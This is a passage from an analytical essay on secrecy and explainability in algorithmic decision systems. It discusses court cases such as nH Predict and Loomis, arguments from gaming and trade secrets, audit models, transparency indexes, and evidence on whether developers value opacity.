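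In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, on the ground that federal Medicare law overrides them. The families could still argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The two sides then fought over documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, told the company to give the families:

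- its policies and training materials on skilled nursing claims since January 2017
- documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement
- any savings it expected on post-acute care, including from buying naviHealth
- records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care
- its internal AI Review Board's documents on the tool, and the names of the board's members

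The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it. It based this on relevance rather than trade secrecy, because it was not persuaded that a claim about who made the decisions depended on the code.

UnitedHealth asked for more time because the records covered nearly a decade, and the judge moved the deadline to 29 April (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August, now over a defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add. The central question of what role nH Predict played remained open.

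Cofone writes that UnitedHealth resisted disclosure because it would have revealed what the system was doing. The court's order does not establish that motive. UnitedHealth mostly objected that the requests were irrelevant or too burdensome, as companies do in ordinary lawsuits, and it had already produced, or begun to produce, documents on the tool's development. The case is stronger evidence for the more modest claim that the company could have published the most revealing figures, refusal rates and appeal results, without disclosing any code.

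### A secret score and a secret ethics report

Eric Loomis got less from the courts than the Minnesota families did. In 2013 the police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, connected him with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing an officer. At sentencing, the judge mentioned that COMPAS had rated him a high risk to the community and gave him six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, because the tool's owner treated its formula as a trade secret and he could not challenge how it had weighed his answers.

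In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's challenge to the use of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score, in his sentencing. It reasoned that he could check whether the questionnaire answers behind his score were correct, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred courts from using the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required a written warning to judges that the tool's developer had claimed trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the factors were weighted. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The justices had asked the lawyers on both sides how the tool worked and got few answers.

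The warning tells judges that nobody in the courtroom can check the score, but they may still consider it. The court did not ask whether the company would have lost anything by showing the formula to Loomis's lawyer in confidence. COMPAS was no more accurate than short rules that anyone can read, so its formula was probably worth little as an invention. Keeping it secret may still have been worth a lot to the company, because a state that saw how simple the formula was might have stopped paying for it.

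The EU spent about €4.5 million of research money on the iBorderCtrl lie detector. The funding agency refused to give Patrick Breyer the project's ethics report, and the EU's General Court partly overturned that refusal. It ruled that the agency should have released passages on general ethical and legal questions but could withhold those describing the project's own technology. The court accepted that the public has an interest in debating whether such technology is desirable, but thought the results the project had to publish would be enough for that debate. Breyer appealed and lost in 2023.

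In both cases the public was paying, through a state contract or a research grant, and the courts largely accepted a company's view of what it needed to keep secret. The Minnesota court, which did not have to rule on trade secrets, asked what the families needed to prove their claim, and they got far more information as a result.

### What secrecy protects

Defenders of secrecy can point to real losses from disclosure. Suppose a lender spends two years and several million building a neural network to assess borrowers. A rival that obtained the weights could copy it in an afternoon and offer cheaper loans, since it would have no development costs to recover. Copyright protects the code but not the method, and a patent would require the lender to publish the method. If companies expect to lose their work like this, fewer will invest in better models, and borrowers who would have qualified under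 a more accurate model will still be refused.

Secrecy can also benefit honest people by making systems harder to game. If a bank announced that it examines transfers above 9,000 to new accounts, thieves would send slightly less. The bank would then have to either delay more payments by ordinary customers or accept more fraud and pass the cost on to everyone. Tax offices keep their criteria for choosing whom to audit secret for the same reason. Secrecy can also protect privacy, since training data may contain medical or financial records that a company has no right to publish.

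Developers of general-purpose AI also defend secrecy on security grounds. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Someone who steals the weights of a powerful model can remove its safeguards. Users can also word requests for help with weapons to avoid a filter if they know exactly how it detects them.

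Disclosure can also put a company at an unfair disadvantage. If it publishes its error rates, it may face lawsuits and bad headlines that a competitor with a worse system avoids by publishing nothing. An honest lender might therefore keep its error rates private even if it would be happy for every lender to publish. This is a good argument for requiring all lenders to publish, but it also means that a lender's silence is weak evidence that it has something to hide.

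Each of these arguments supports withholding only particular information from a particular audience. Thieves could use the 9,000 threshold, but knowing what share of honest customers' payments the bank blocks would not help them.

### When gaming and trade secrets are good reasons

In 2026, Cofone and the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg set out when the two usual defences of secrecy hold. They treat secrecy as a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts for a principal who cannot fully see what the agent is doing. A homeowner who knows nothing about plumbing has this problem with a plumber. In their account, when an organisation makes important decisions about people, it is the agent and the public is the principal.

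This is natural for a welfare office but less so for a private lender, which works for its shareholders. Cofone and Strandburg reply that anti-discrimination and other laws already give lenders, employers and landlords duties to the public, and that outsiders cannot easily see whether they fulfil them. They admit that people disagree about how far such duties should go. Someone who thinks a lender owes applicants only honesty and compliance with the law will demand less disclosure than Cofone and Strandburg do.

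On their account, disclosure makes gaming a serious danger only if four conditions hold:

1. The system judges people by an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
2. The information concerns something people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they would gain.
4. The change makes them look more deserving without making them more deserving.

The lender's two-condition rule does not meet these conditions. Applicants cannot undo a recent default, and one who raises their income to 30,000 is in fact better able to repay. They could lie about their income, but the lender can ask for payslips. Suppose instead that the network gives lower scores to people who apply after midnight. If the lender announced this, risky borrowers would apply during the day and the signal would become useless. The lender therefore has a fair reason to keep that one factor from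 the public, but this reason does not justify hiding it from a regulator or concealing how often the network is wrong.

Some people who changed their behaviour would be correcting a mistake rather than gaming the system. A nurse who works late shifts and applies for a loan at 1 a.m. is no worse a risk than her neighbours. If she learned that the lender counts late applications as a sign of risk and applied at noon instead, the lender would be more likely to judge her correctly. Cofone and Strandburg point out that decision-makers tend to count such people as a drawback of disclosure when they are a benefit.

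The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that in 2022 naviHealth told employees who took calls from care providers not to "give providers answers to the questions" that UnitedHealthcare used in deciding requests. The instruction may have come from a fear of gaming. Nursing facilities earn money from longer stays, so the insurer could reasonably worry that they would learn which answers secured approval. That worry would not explain keeping refusal rates from the public.

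Cofone and Strandburg argue that highly accurate systems are usually hard to game, because people can rarely fake the signals that make them accurate. They allow a narrow exception for accurate signals that people can make useless at will. For example, police can identify gang members by where the gang meets, until the gang finds out and meets elsewhere. The exception may be wider than they suggest. In fraud detection and computer security, opponents are always looking for such signals, so an accurate detector may be useless a week after its owner publishes it.

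On this account, trade secrecy is justified because it encourages innovation, so a developer has a good claim to secrecy only if competitors could use the information and the developer could not otherwise recover its costs. The claim is weak when a government builds its own system, or pays a company to build one, because the public has already covered the cost. Secrets about decision systems also tend to last longer than other trade secrets, because a rival cannot buy a lender's refusals and study them the way it can buy a phone and take it apart.

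### Error patterns as a trigger for disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg propose that organisations making important decisions should have to publish how favourable and unfavourable decisions are distributed across social groups, along with an error profile showing how often the system wrongly favours or wrongly turns down people in each group. Neither disclosure helps anyone game or copy the system. If the pattern looks suspicious, the organisation should have to disclose more unless it can justify the pattern. More sensitive information, such as the code, could go only to auditors, regulators or the other side in a lawsuit.

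In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County with their later arrests, without seeing the formula behind the scores. Among people who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Among people who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. The overall error rates for the two groups were similar, so a single accuracy figure would have hidden these differences.

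But the pattern did not prove bias or self-interest. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues then proved that when two groups have different rates of rearrest, an imperfect score cannot meet this standard and also make each kind of error at the same rate in both groups. Even an honest designer would have to choose between the two. Organisations should therefore be able to rebut the presumption, as Cofone and Strandburg propose.

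They also suggest comparing an organisation's excuses for secrecy with its conduct. If the lender approves many people who go on to default, it evidently tolerates undeserved approvals. If it then refuses to disclose anything on the grounds that gaming might produce a few more, the excuse is hard to believe.

In practice, organisations often do not know which of their decisions were wrong. Cofone and Strandburg answer that organisations can estimate their errors from test data or by closely reviewing a sample of cases, and that failing to produce any estimate is a warning sign. For a lender, even a close review cannot show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants the network would refuse and see who repays, though it would lose money on some of these loans.

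### Audits aimed at the conflict of interest

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show why it can be a mistake to allow only AI models that a regulator can read in full. Cofone and Strandburg want more disclosure, but that does not necessarily make such a rule the safest one.

In one model of lending regulation, a lender builds a scoring formula and is overseen by a regulator with somewhat different goals, who might want smaller gaps between racial groups or more caution about a recession. The lender's best formula is too complicated for the regulator to understand, so the regulator sees only a simple summary of how scores vary with a few chosen inputs. The regulator can ban complicated formulas, which gives it full control over a cruder one. Or it can allow them and require the summary to show certain results, leaving the lender free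 to decide the rest.

Let L be the score the lender would give each applicant and R the score the regulator would prefer. When the two disagree about the right scores, allowing complicated formulas is better for the regulator if

(average squared part of L − R that the summary misses) < (average squared part of R that a simple model misses)

A ban on complex models is worthwhile only when the damage the lender can do out of the regulator's sight outweighs the accuracy the regulator gives up by insisting on a simple model. That happens only when the disagreement between lender and regulator is harder to summarise than good lending itself.

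An example adapted from Blattner and colleagues shows how this works. Half of all applicants have a past default. Thirty percent have a loan secured on their home, and that share is the same among those with and without a default. If an applicant has a home loan, the lender adds 5 percentage points to the predicted chance of repayment, because in normal times a home loan is a good sign. The regulator is thinking of a recession and would subtract 10. The lender and regulator agree about the effect of a past default, including that it differs by 20 points depending on whether the applicant has a home loan.

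| Policy | Average squared distance from the regulator's ideal scores |
|---|---|
| Simple model that uses only defaults | 42 |
| Complicated model, with a summary of how it treats defaults | 47 |
| Complicated model, with a summary of how it treats home loans | 0 |

The simple model loses 21 by ignoring home loans and another 21 by missing how they interact with defaults. A summary of home loans lets the regulator correct the one point on which it and the lender disagree, and the lender has no reason to get anything else wrong. If the summary covers defaults instead, the regulator controls something on which they already agree, and the lender goes on rewarding home loans. But many explanation tools would choose defaults, because they try to explain as much of the score as possible and defaults vary more among applicants.

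Blattner and colleagues then tested the idea on about 300,000 American credit card accounts, with 518 facts about each borrower. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%. The regulator wants to narrow the gap in scores between minority and other applicants.

| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated, no audit | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
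| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complicated, general audit | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complicated, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The general audit used the five inputs that best predicted repayment, and the targeted audit used the five that best predicted whether an applicant belonged to a minority. The targeted audit almost eliminated the gap, and the complicated model still predicted better than either simple model.

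This is a strong argument against banning every model that a regulator cannot read, but it has limits. The simple models were linear regressions on five inputs. An additive model such as the EBM can be far more accurate while remaining readable, so the result is only weak evidence against Rudin's proposals. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows what data the lender has and receives an honest summary.

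Most importantly, the regulator has to know where the conflict is. An auditor checking whether the hospital algorithm predicted costs accurately would have missed that cost was the wrong target. Error profiles could help, since regulators can use an unexpected gap between groups to decide what to audit next.

### Confidentiality or manufactured ignorance

The sociologist Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part of 2022, makes the more serious accusation that AI companies strategically produce ignorance. She calls this "algorithmic agnotology." Agnotology is the study of how people create and maintain ignorance. The historian Robert Proctor popularized the word through his work on the tobacco industry, whose publicists said it was an open question whether smoking causes cancer while its own scientists had evidence that it does. A tobacco executive described doubt as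 "our product" in a 1969 memo.

Campolo and Crawford's "enchanted determinism" concerned the way people talk about AI. Nelson's claim is about what companies do, so evidence can count for or against it. The difficulty is that a company protecting its secrets and a company producing ignorance will both decline to answer questions. Several kinds of evidence could tell them apart:

- *What the company withholds.* Ordinary confidentiality covers information that rivals or attackers could use. It does not explain why a company would hide how often its product harms people.
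- *Whether it is selective.* A company that publishes a test when the result is good and drops it when the result is bad is not protecting the test.
- *Whether it stops others from finding out.* Keeping one's own records private differs from obstructing people who collect their own.
- *What it knew.* Internal documents may show that staff had an answer while the company said in public that nobody did.

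There is some evidence of the third kind. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using data from volunteers to study political advertising on the site. Facebook said its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, but a commission official said that was inaccurate. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Neither case involved a trade secret in the usual sense, since the researchers were not seeking Facebook's code and former employees can criticise OpenAI without revealing its methods.

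These examples show companies obstructing outside knowledge of their systems, but not an industry-wide strategy like the one that millions of pages of internal documents revealed among tobacco companies. The nH Predict documents could provide evidence of the fourth kind if they become public, but so far only the parties have them.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the developers of large AI models on what they disclose. Its 100 questions cover topics including training data, computing power, risks and use.

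| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) |

The average rose and then lost most of that gain. Changes in the index explain part of this. In 2024 the researchers began inviting companies to submit unpublished information, and in 2025 they made the questions harder and scored a different group of companies. But some of the decline was real. Meta fell from 60 to 31 between the last two editions, and it had released its Llama 4 models without the kind of technical report it published for earlier ones.

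In 2025 the companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Competition and the fear of copyright lawsuits can explain silence about data and computing power. Competition is a poorer explanation for silence about effects, though some companies may not have measured them. IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial developer can answer nearly all of the questions. However, IBM mostly sells to businesses that want such information, and its models are not among the most capable, so it has less to lose by answering. The index measures how much companies withhold, which is the evidence required for the third premise of the charge, but it doesn't measure their reasons.

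### Why governments keep systems secret

Officials have reasons other than competition to prefer secrecy, the most respectable being the fear that people will game the system. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to search combined public records for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government would not reveal the risk model, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour to it. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI as a violation of the right to private life. One reason was that nobody outside the government could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated against the poorer neighbourhoods where officials had used it.

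Officials also want to avoid blame. Cofone and Strandburg note that an official who releases a defendant before trial will be blamed if that person commits a crime, while few people notice a defendant jailed for no good reason. Such an official has a motive to choose a tool that errs towards detention and to keep its error rates private. Police forces have a similar motive. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that a company had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, about where crimes would happen. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime. A police force may complain when such software misses a crime, but the residents of a wrongly flagged street usually don't learn that it was flagged.

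When a government agency buys an AI system, the vendor's secrets can become the agency's too. If the agency signs a confidentiality agreement, it can truthfully tell citizens that it isn't allowed to answer their questions. It may not know the answers either, as the hearing in the Loomis case suggested. The agency could avoid the restriction by insisting on the right to disclose before it signs.

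Secrecy about an automated system may have little to do with its technology, as in the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly across the year. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy advised that this method was not consistent with the law. When people appealed to a tribunal, some of its members agreed and cancelled the debts. The government did not challenge these rulings in a higher tribunal, whose decisions are normally public. The lower tribunal did not publish its own, so most people with the same kind of debt never heard about them, and the scheme continued until late 2019. Officials kept their own lawyers' doubts about the debts' legality from the public, although disclosing them would have given rivals nothing to copy and claimants no way to game the system.

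## Whether developers value inexplicability

Some critics of AI claim that developers not only keep secrets but like their systems to be inexplicable even to the people who build them. Evidence of secrecy does not establish that motive. The Australian officials who kept their lawyers' doubts private benefited from secrecy, but they knew exactly how the government calculated the debts and would have gained nothing from a method they could not follow themselves.

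### Four attitudes to a network that nobody can follow

The lender's staff might feel any of four ways about owning a network they can't explain:

- They prize its inexplicability for itself. The mystery impresses them, and they would be a little disappointed to learn how the network works.
- They want it to be inexplicable for profit or legal protection, perhaps because customers pay more for something that seems magical, or because a court would struggle to prove what went wrong.
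- They tolerate the inexplicability because the network predicts better than anything they can read.
- They dislike it and spend time or money trying to reduce it.

Suppose an inventor offers the lender a free tool that makes the network completely understandable, but only to the lender's own engineers, and changes none of its predictions. A lender that wanted only secrecy would accept, since a company that understands its model while its rivals do not has a valuable secret. A lender that merely tolerated the opacity would also accept, and one that was trying to reduce it would have paid for the tool. A lender that valued the opacity itself would refuse. A lender that feared what a court might find in its engineers' notes would also refuse, but it would accept if it were promised immunity from lawsuits.

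Nobody can make that offer yet, but developers do face weaker versions of it. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) describes a system that pairs a black box with a short list of readable rules and lets the user choose between them. In its credit example, the rules could decide 40% of applications with a 0.2% loss in accuracy, 70% with a 0.3% loss, or all of them with a 2.8% loss. A lender that rejected only the 100% option might care about accuracy. If it also rejected the 70% option, accuracy would be a poor excuse, although habit or the cost of new software could still explain the refusal.

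These attitudes may also coexist within a company. Engineers may be trying to understand the network while managers tolerate its opacity and lawyers privately welcome it.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In his speech he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had worked, up to a point, since alchemists helped develop metallurgy, dyes and glass-making. But they also believed theories that later scientists had to discard. Rahimi thought this way of working was fine for photo-sharing services, but not for systems that affect health care and public debate.

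One of his examples was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers. Engineers used it almost everywhere because it sped up training, but there was little evidence for the standard explanation they repeated of why it worked.

Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, replied online that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. His argument went roughly like this:

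1. Inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics.
2. Researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked well, partly because other methods were easier to prove theorems about.
3. To shun methods that work until someone can explain them would repeat that mistake.
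4. Researchers should therefore use such methods and try to understand them as they go.

LeCun agreed that the field needed better theory, so neither man was defending inexplicability. They disagreed about how much of it to tolerate in the meantime. LeCun's examples don't settle that, because people could use a telescope safely without a theory of optics, but early steam boilers killed people when they burst.

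Their quarrel was also about training methods rather than individual decisions. A researcher could explain why batch normalisation speeds up training without knowing why the lender's network refused a particular applicant. LeCun did take a side on explaining individual decisions at the same conference, when he and Kilian Weinberger argued in a staged debate that interpretability is not necessary for machine learning.

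Other prominent researchers have been as blunt about tolerating inexplicability. Hinton told the magazine *Wired* in 2018 that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted that developers explain how their systems work, because people cannot explain how they do most things either. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information". He thought that a complicated but accurate model could teach a scientist more about the world than a simple and inaccurate one, so he was not praising inexplicability for its own sake. But these are public statements by a few famous people, and a researcher who privately enjoyed the mystery would have had good reason to say the same.

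### What the most-cited papers praise

Research papers offer broader evidence, because authors have to tell reviewers what is good about their work. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. In each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, they marked every sentence that presented some property as desirable. They found more than 3,500 such sentences and drew up a list of 59 values.

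Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, and building on past work in 88%. Quantitative evidence appeared in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Only two papers mentioned that the work might do harm.

Interpretability is not among these leading values. The researchers later trained simple software to recognise each value that had at least 20 marked sentences, and interpretability was not one of those values. If they counted it as a value of its own, fewer than 20 of the 3,500 sentences praised it.

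A different value, "understanding (for researchers)", did make that list. It applies to at least eleven sentences in a random sample of 100, and two of the eleven are about why batch normalisation works, the question Rahimi had raised. These researchers wanted to understand their own tools, but they seldom presented a model as better because other people could understand it.

Nothing on the list resembles inexplicability or mystery. This is only weak evidence against the idea that researchers prize it. As Birhane and colleagues point out, authors write these papers to win reviewers' approval, and nobody would present inexplicability to a reviewer as a method's strength.

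Performance ranks first in both counts, but the exact percentages depend on how the researchers sorted the sentences. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), reports an earlier count of the same papers, with performance at 87%. The published count treats accuracy and "state-of-the-art" results as kinds of performance, which may explain part of the increase.

The age of the papers matters more. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Gupta, 2021), a summary of the study with the same title, suggests that some omissions may be due to how little people discussed AI's effects on society in 2008 and 2009. The same is true of interpretability, since DARPA did not call for explainable systems until 2016. This doesn't explain the omissions in papers from 2018 and 2019, but many of those had little reason to mention interpretability. A paper about faster training can leave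 out explainability for the same reason that a paper about car engines leaves out seat belts. The omission suggests that the researchers gave explainability a low priority, not that they were hostile to it.

A much larger follow-up did not test what the earlier study implies about explanations, because it did not measure interpretability. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) used word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They found that work on computer vision and similar subjects stresses performance, generalisability and novelty, which fits the earlier result. The values closest to interpretability are simplicity, openness and "understanding", and the last of these covers theory and the study of phenomena in general.

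A field can also end up with opaque models without anyone choosing opacity. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) describes how this could have happened with deep learning. In 2012 a deep network did very well in ImageNet, a photograph classification contest. Researchers took this as a sign that such networks would succeed elsewhere, and companies built software and chips to suit them. Researchers then increasingly compared methods under conditions that favour deep networks, with huge datasets, plenty of computing power, and predictive accuracy as the usual measure of success. Readable models tend to do worse under these conditions, so fewer people work on improving them and they fall further behind.

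On this account, a young researcher may pick a neural network because of the available tools, data and prizes, without any view about explanation, and so tolerate opacity only passively. This toleration looks less innocent than it does in LeCun's version, because the performance that supposedly justifies the opacity is partly a product of what the field chose to measure and fund.

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, gives another reason not to infer motives from technical choices. Fazelpour argues that a measured trade-off between accuracy and interpretability does not reveal a conflict between the values behind them, although researchers and policymakers often assume it does. If the lender's readable model makes nine more mistakes per thousand than its network, that is a fact about two models and one set of records, and it does not show that a lender which keeps the network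 cares little about understanding.

### People who work on explanations

Many researchers are trying to reduce opacity. Moshkovitz and colleagues found 617 papers about explainability at three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, in 2023 and 2024. That is about 4% of the roughly 15,500 papers the conferences accepted in those years. The researchers had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each paper and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about it. They checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22.

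By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve, and 11% included a study with users. Lipton had made a similar complaint in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), writing that conferences would publish algorithms that were claimed to be interpretable but not work on the foundations of such claims. Lipton blamed academic careers, which depend on technical results. So although these researchers are trying to reduce opacity, they are rewarded more for inventing explanation methods than for testing whether those methods explain anything.

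Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 users of explanation methods, who could name more than one goal. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug, but only three (8.8%) mentioned complying with regulations. On its face, this suggests that people who build models want explanations for their own work, not because the law requires them. An engineer who uses SHAP to find out why the lender's network fails on self-employed applicants sees its opacity as a nuisance.

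The sample can't show how common this attitude is. It may be biased towards satisfied users, and everyone in it had experience with explanation methods, so a developer who liked black boxes, or whose lawyers had advised against looking inside one, would have had no reason to take part. The low figure for compliance is also hard to interpret, since in many companies lawyers and risk managers handle compliance, rather than the people who run the software.

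"Increasing trust" is also an ambiguous goal. Some who chose it may have wanted customers to trust the model only as far as was warranted, while others may have wanted customers to stop asking questions. A company can want explanations for reassurance without much wanting to understand its model. Eight of the 34 either did not check whether their explanations were faithful or assumed they were.

Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people at start-ups, established companies outside the technology industry, an investment firm and a city government. The interviewees wanted explanations to build trust and to use a model's outputs responsibly, but few of their organisations had invested in tools to produce them, and those that had found only limited success. Most of the organisations were small and had tight budgets. One could not afford to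 train its model several times and keep the best version, which large companies do routinely.

The head of analytics at a small property company said that Amazon's ready-made tools were "good products" but involved "a lot of black box work". The company relied on them to meet its users' expectations, but it also wanted software that it could audit, debug and control. It put up with the opacity because the alternative was to build everything itself. The interviewee would not have been able to tell whether the opacity came from the vendor's secrecy or the model's complexity.

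Larger companies are not necessarily better at using explanations. Hopkins and Booth cite a study at a large technology company, presumably Microsoft, in which data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much and generally could not say what the tools' charts meant. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), another interview study, included people whose models served millions of users a day or supported life-and-death decisions. It treats interpretability as something teams need to work together, because colleagues have to discuss a model and agree on what to do with it. That gives them a practical reason to dislike a model they can't explain to one another.

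Broad surveys of AI researchers rarely ask whether they want explainable systems. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Only 20% of those asked about explanations thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. These answers are forecasts, so they don't show whether the researchers wanted users to know those reasons.

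Organisations' public principles express a wish for transparency, but they are easy to publish. *ABOUT ML* (2019) reports that 47 of 50 statements of AI principles mentioned transparency, yet in 2025 developers of large AI models still disclosed, on average, less than half of the information covered by the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *ABOUT ML* also notes that teams and organisations interpret "transparency" differently, so a company could sincerely endorse it and mean only that it would tell people when they were talking to a machine.

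### Whether mystery pays

If customers prefer products that seem magical, developers have a financial reason to preserve that impression. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel published evidence of such a preference in the *Journal of Marketing* in 2025. Across several studies and a comparison of countries, they found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. In one study, students who understood AI less well were more likely to say they would use it for their assignments.

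People who knew less about AI were more drawn to it, even though they tended to think it less capable and less ethical and were somewhat more afraid of it. They were also more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to require human qualities, such as writing a poem or giving emotional support. The pattern weakened or reversed for tasks that do not seem especially human, such as analysing test results. Tully and colleagues concluded that teaching people how AI works could make it less appealing, and that companies might benefit from keeping an aura of magic around it.

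That gives sellers a real commercial incentive to avoid explaining AI to customers, but not to build systems that nobody understands. Customers who know little about AI would be just as impressed by a program that its engineers could follow line by line. The finding therefore bears much more on advertising and secrecy than on the choice between a readable model and a neural network. The studies also measured consumers' attitudes, not sellers' plans. Unlike most consumers, a bank or hospital choosing a system has staff whose job is to ask how it works.

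Lay people say they want explanations when researchers ask them directly. In seven studies with 2,475 people, published in 2022, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues found that participants valued interpretability in many uses of AI, most of all when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. But when participants had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first, especially in those same situations.

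How much people value explanations depends on the decision and on how much time they have to think about it. In 2019 two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members, spent several days hearing from experts and discussing four uses of AI. For diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, the jurors mostly preferred the more accurate system. For choosing job candidates and deciding which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme, they thought explanations at least as important as accuracy. Deciding on a loan is more like choosing a job candidate than diagnosing a stroke, so these jurors might have wanted the lender to give up some accuracy for an explanation. Together, the two studies suggest that buyers reward performance and often accept opacity, but not that people who think about the choice would pay extra for opacity.

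Inexplicability can still be profitable when a company has to disclose its model and can no longer rely on secrecy. If a regulator publishes the two-condition rule, every competitor can use it immediately, and customers may wonder why they paid for it. A published network is easy to copy too, but customers can't see from its weights whether it does anything clever. A vendor that expects disclosure therefore has some reason to prefer complexity. The financiers Pasquale describes had the same reason to make their transactions more complicated in response to disclosure rules, although they presumably wanted to understand the transactions themselves.

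The most likely reason for a company to prefer not to understand its own system is legal protection. Someone injured by a product normally has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which is difficult if nobody can say what the product did. European legislators changed the rules to address this problem. For products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, courts can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Without such a rule, a company might well face less legal risk if nobody could explain its system.

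A company that studies how its system works also creates documents that a court can order it to disclose. The judge in the nH Predict case ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its AI Review Board's documents on the tool, and a company with no such board would have had less to hand over. But ignorance doesn't protect an American lender, which breaks the law if it can't identify its reasons for refusing an applicant. The incentive to avoid understanding a system is strongest where a victim has to prove something and weakest where the company has to explain itself. No public document shows a developer choosing an inexplicable model for this reason, but that is weak evidence either way, because such a document would be damaging and few companies would write one.

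### Judging motives from what developers do

The evidence best fits the view that developers tolerate opacity. This view accounts for what LeCun and Hinton have said, for the place of performance at the top of the papers' values, and for the property company that bought tools it could not audit. A smaller group is working to reduce the opacity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field as a whole enjoys it. There is very little evidence that anyone values inexplicability for its own sake. Admiration for AlphaGo's 37th move may come closest, but people admired the move because it was brilliant and unexpected. DeepMind did not value the mystery either, since it later searched inside AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, for chess ideas that human players lacked. Its researchers taught some of these ideas to four grandmasters, who got better at solving positions that used them.

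It is harder to judge whether developers value inexplicability for profit or legal protection, because their public statements could not reveal it. A developer who tolerated opacity and one who welcomed it as protection against lawsuits would publish the same papers, sign the same principles and give the same survey answers. Their budgets and choices might differ. FICO's choice of an interpretable method for its credit scores is better evidence of its priorities than a statement of principles would be.

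Most such choices happen in private. An outsider who sees the lender using a network does not know whether its analysts tried a readable model, how well that model did, or who decided against it. Rudin's proposal that organisations report the accuracy of interpretable methods alongside their black boxes would put part of this on record. If the lender reported that a readable model made the same number of mistakes as the network it kept, it could no longer claim to tolerate opacity for the sake of performance. It might still have an ordinary reason, such as the cost of switching, but someone could ask what it was.

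## Whether frontier models must be understood before they are used

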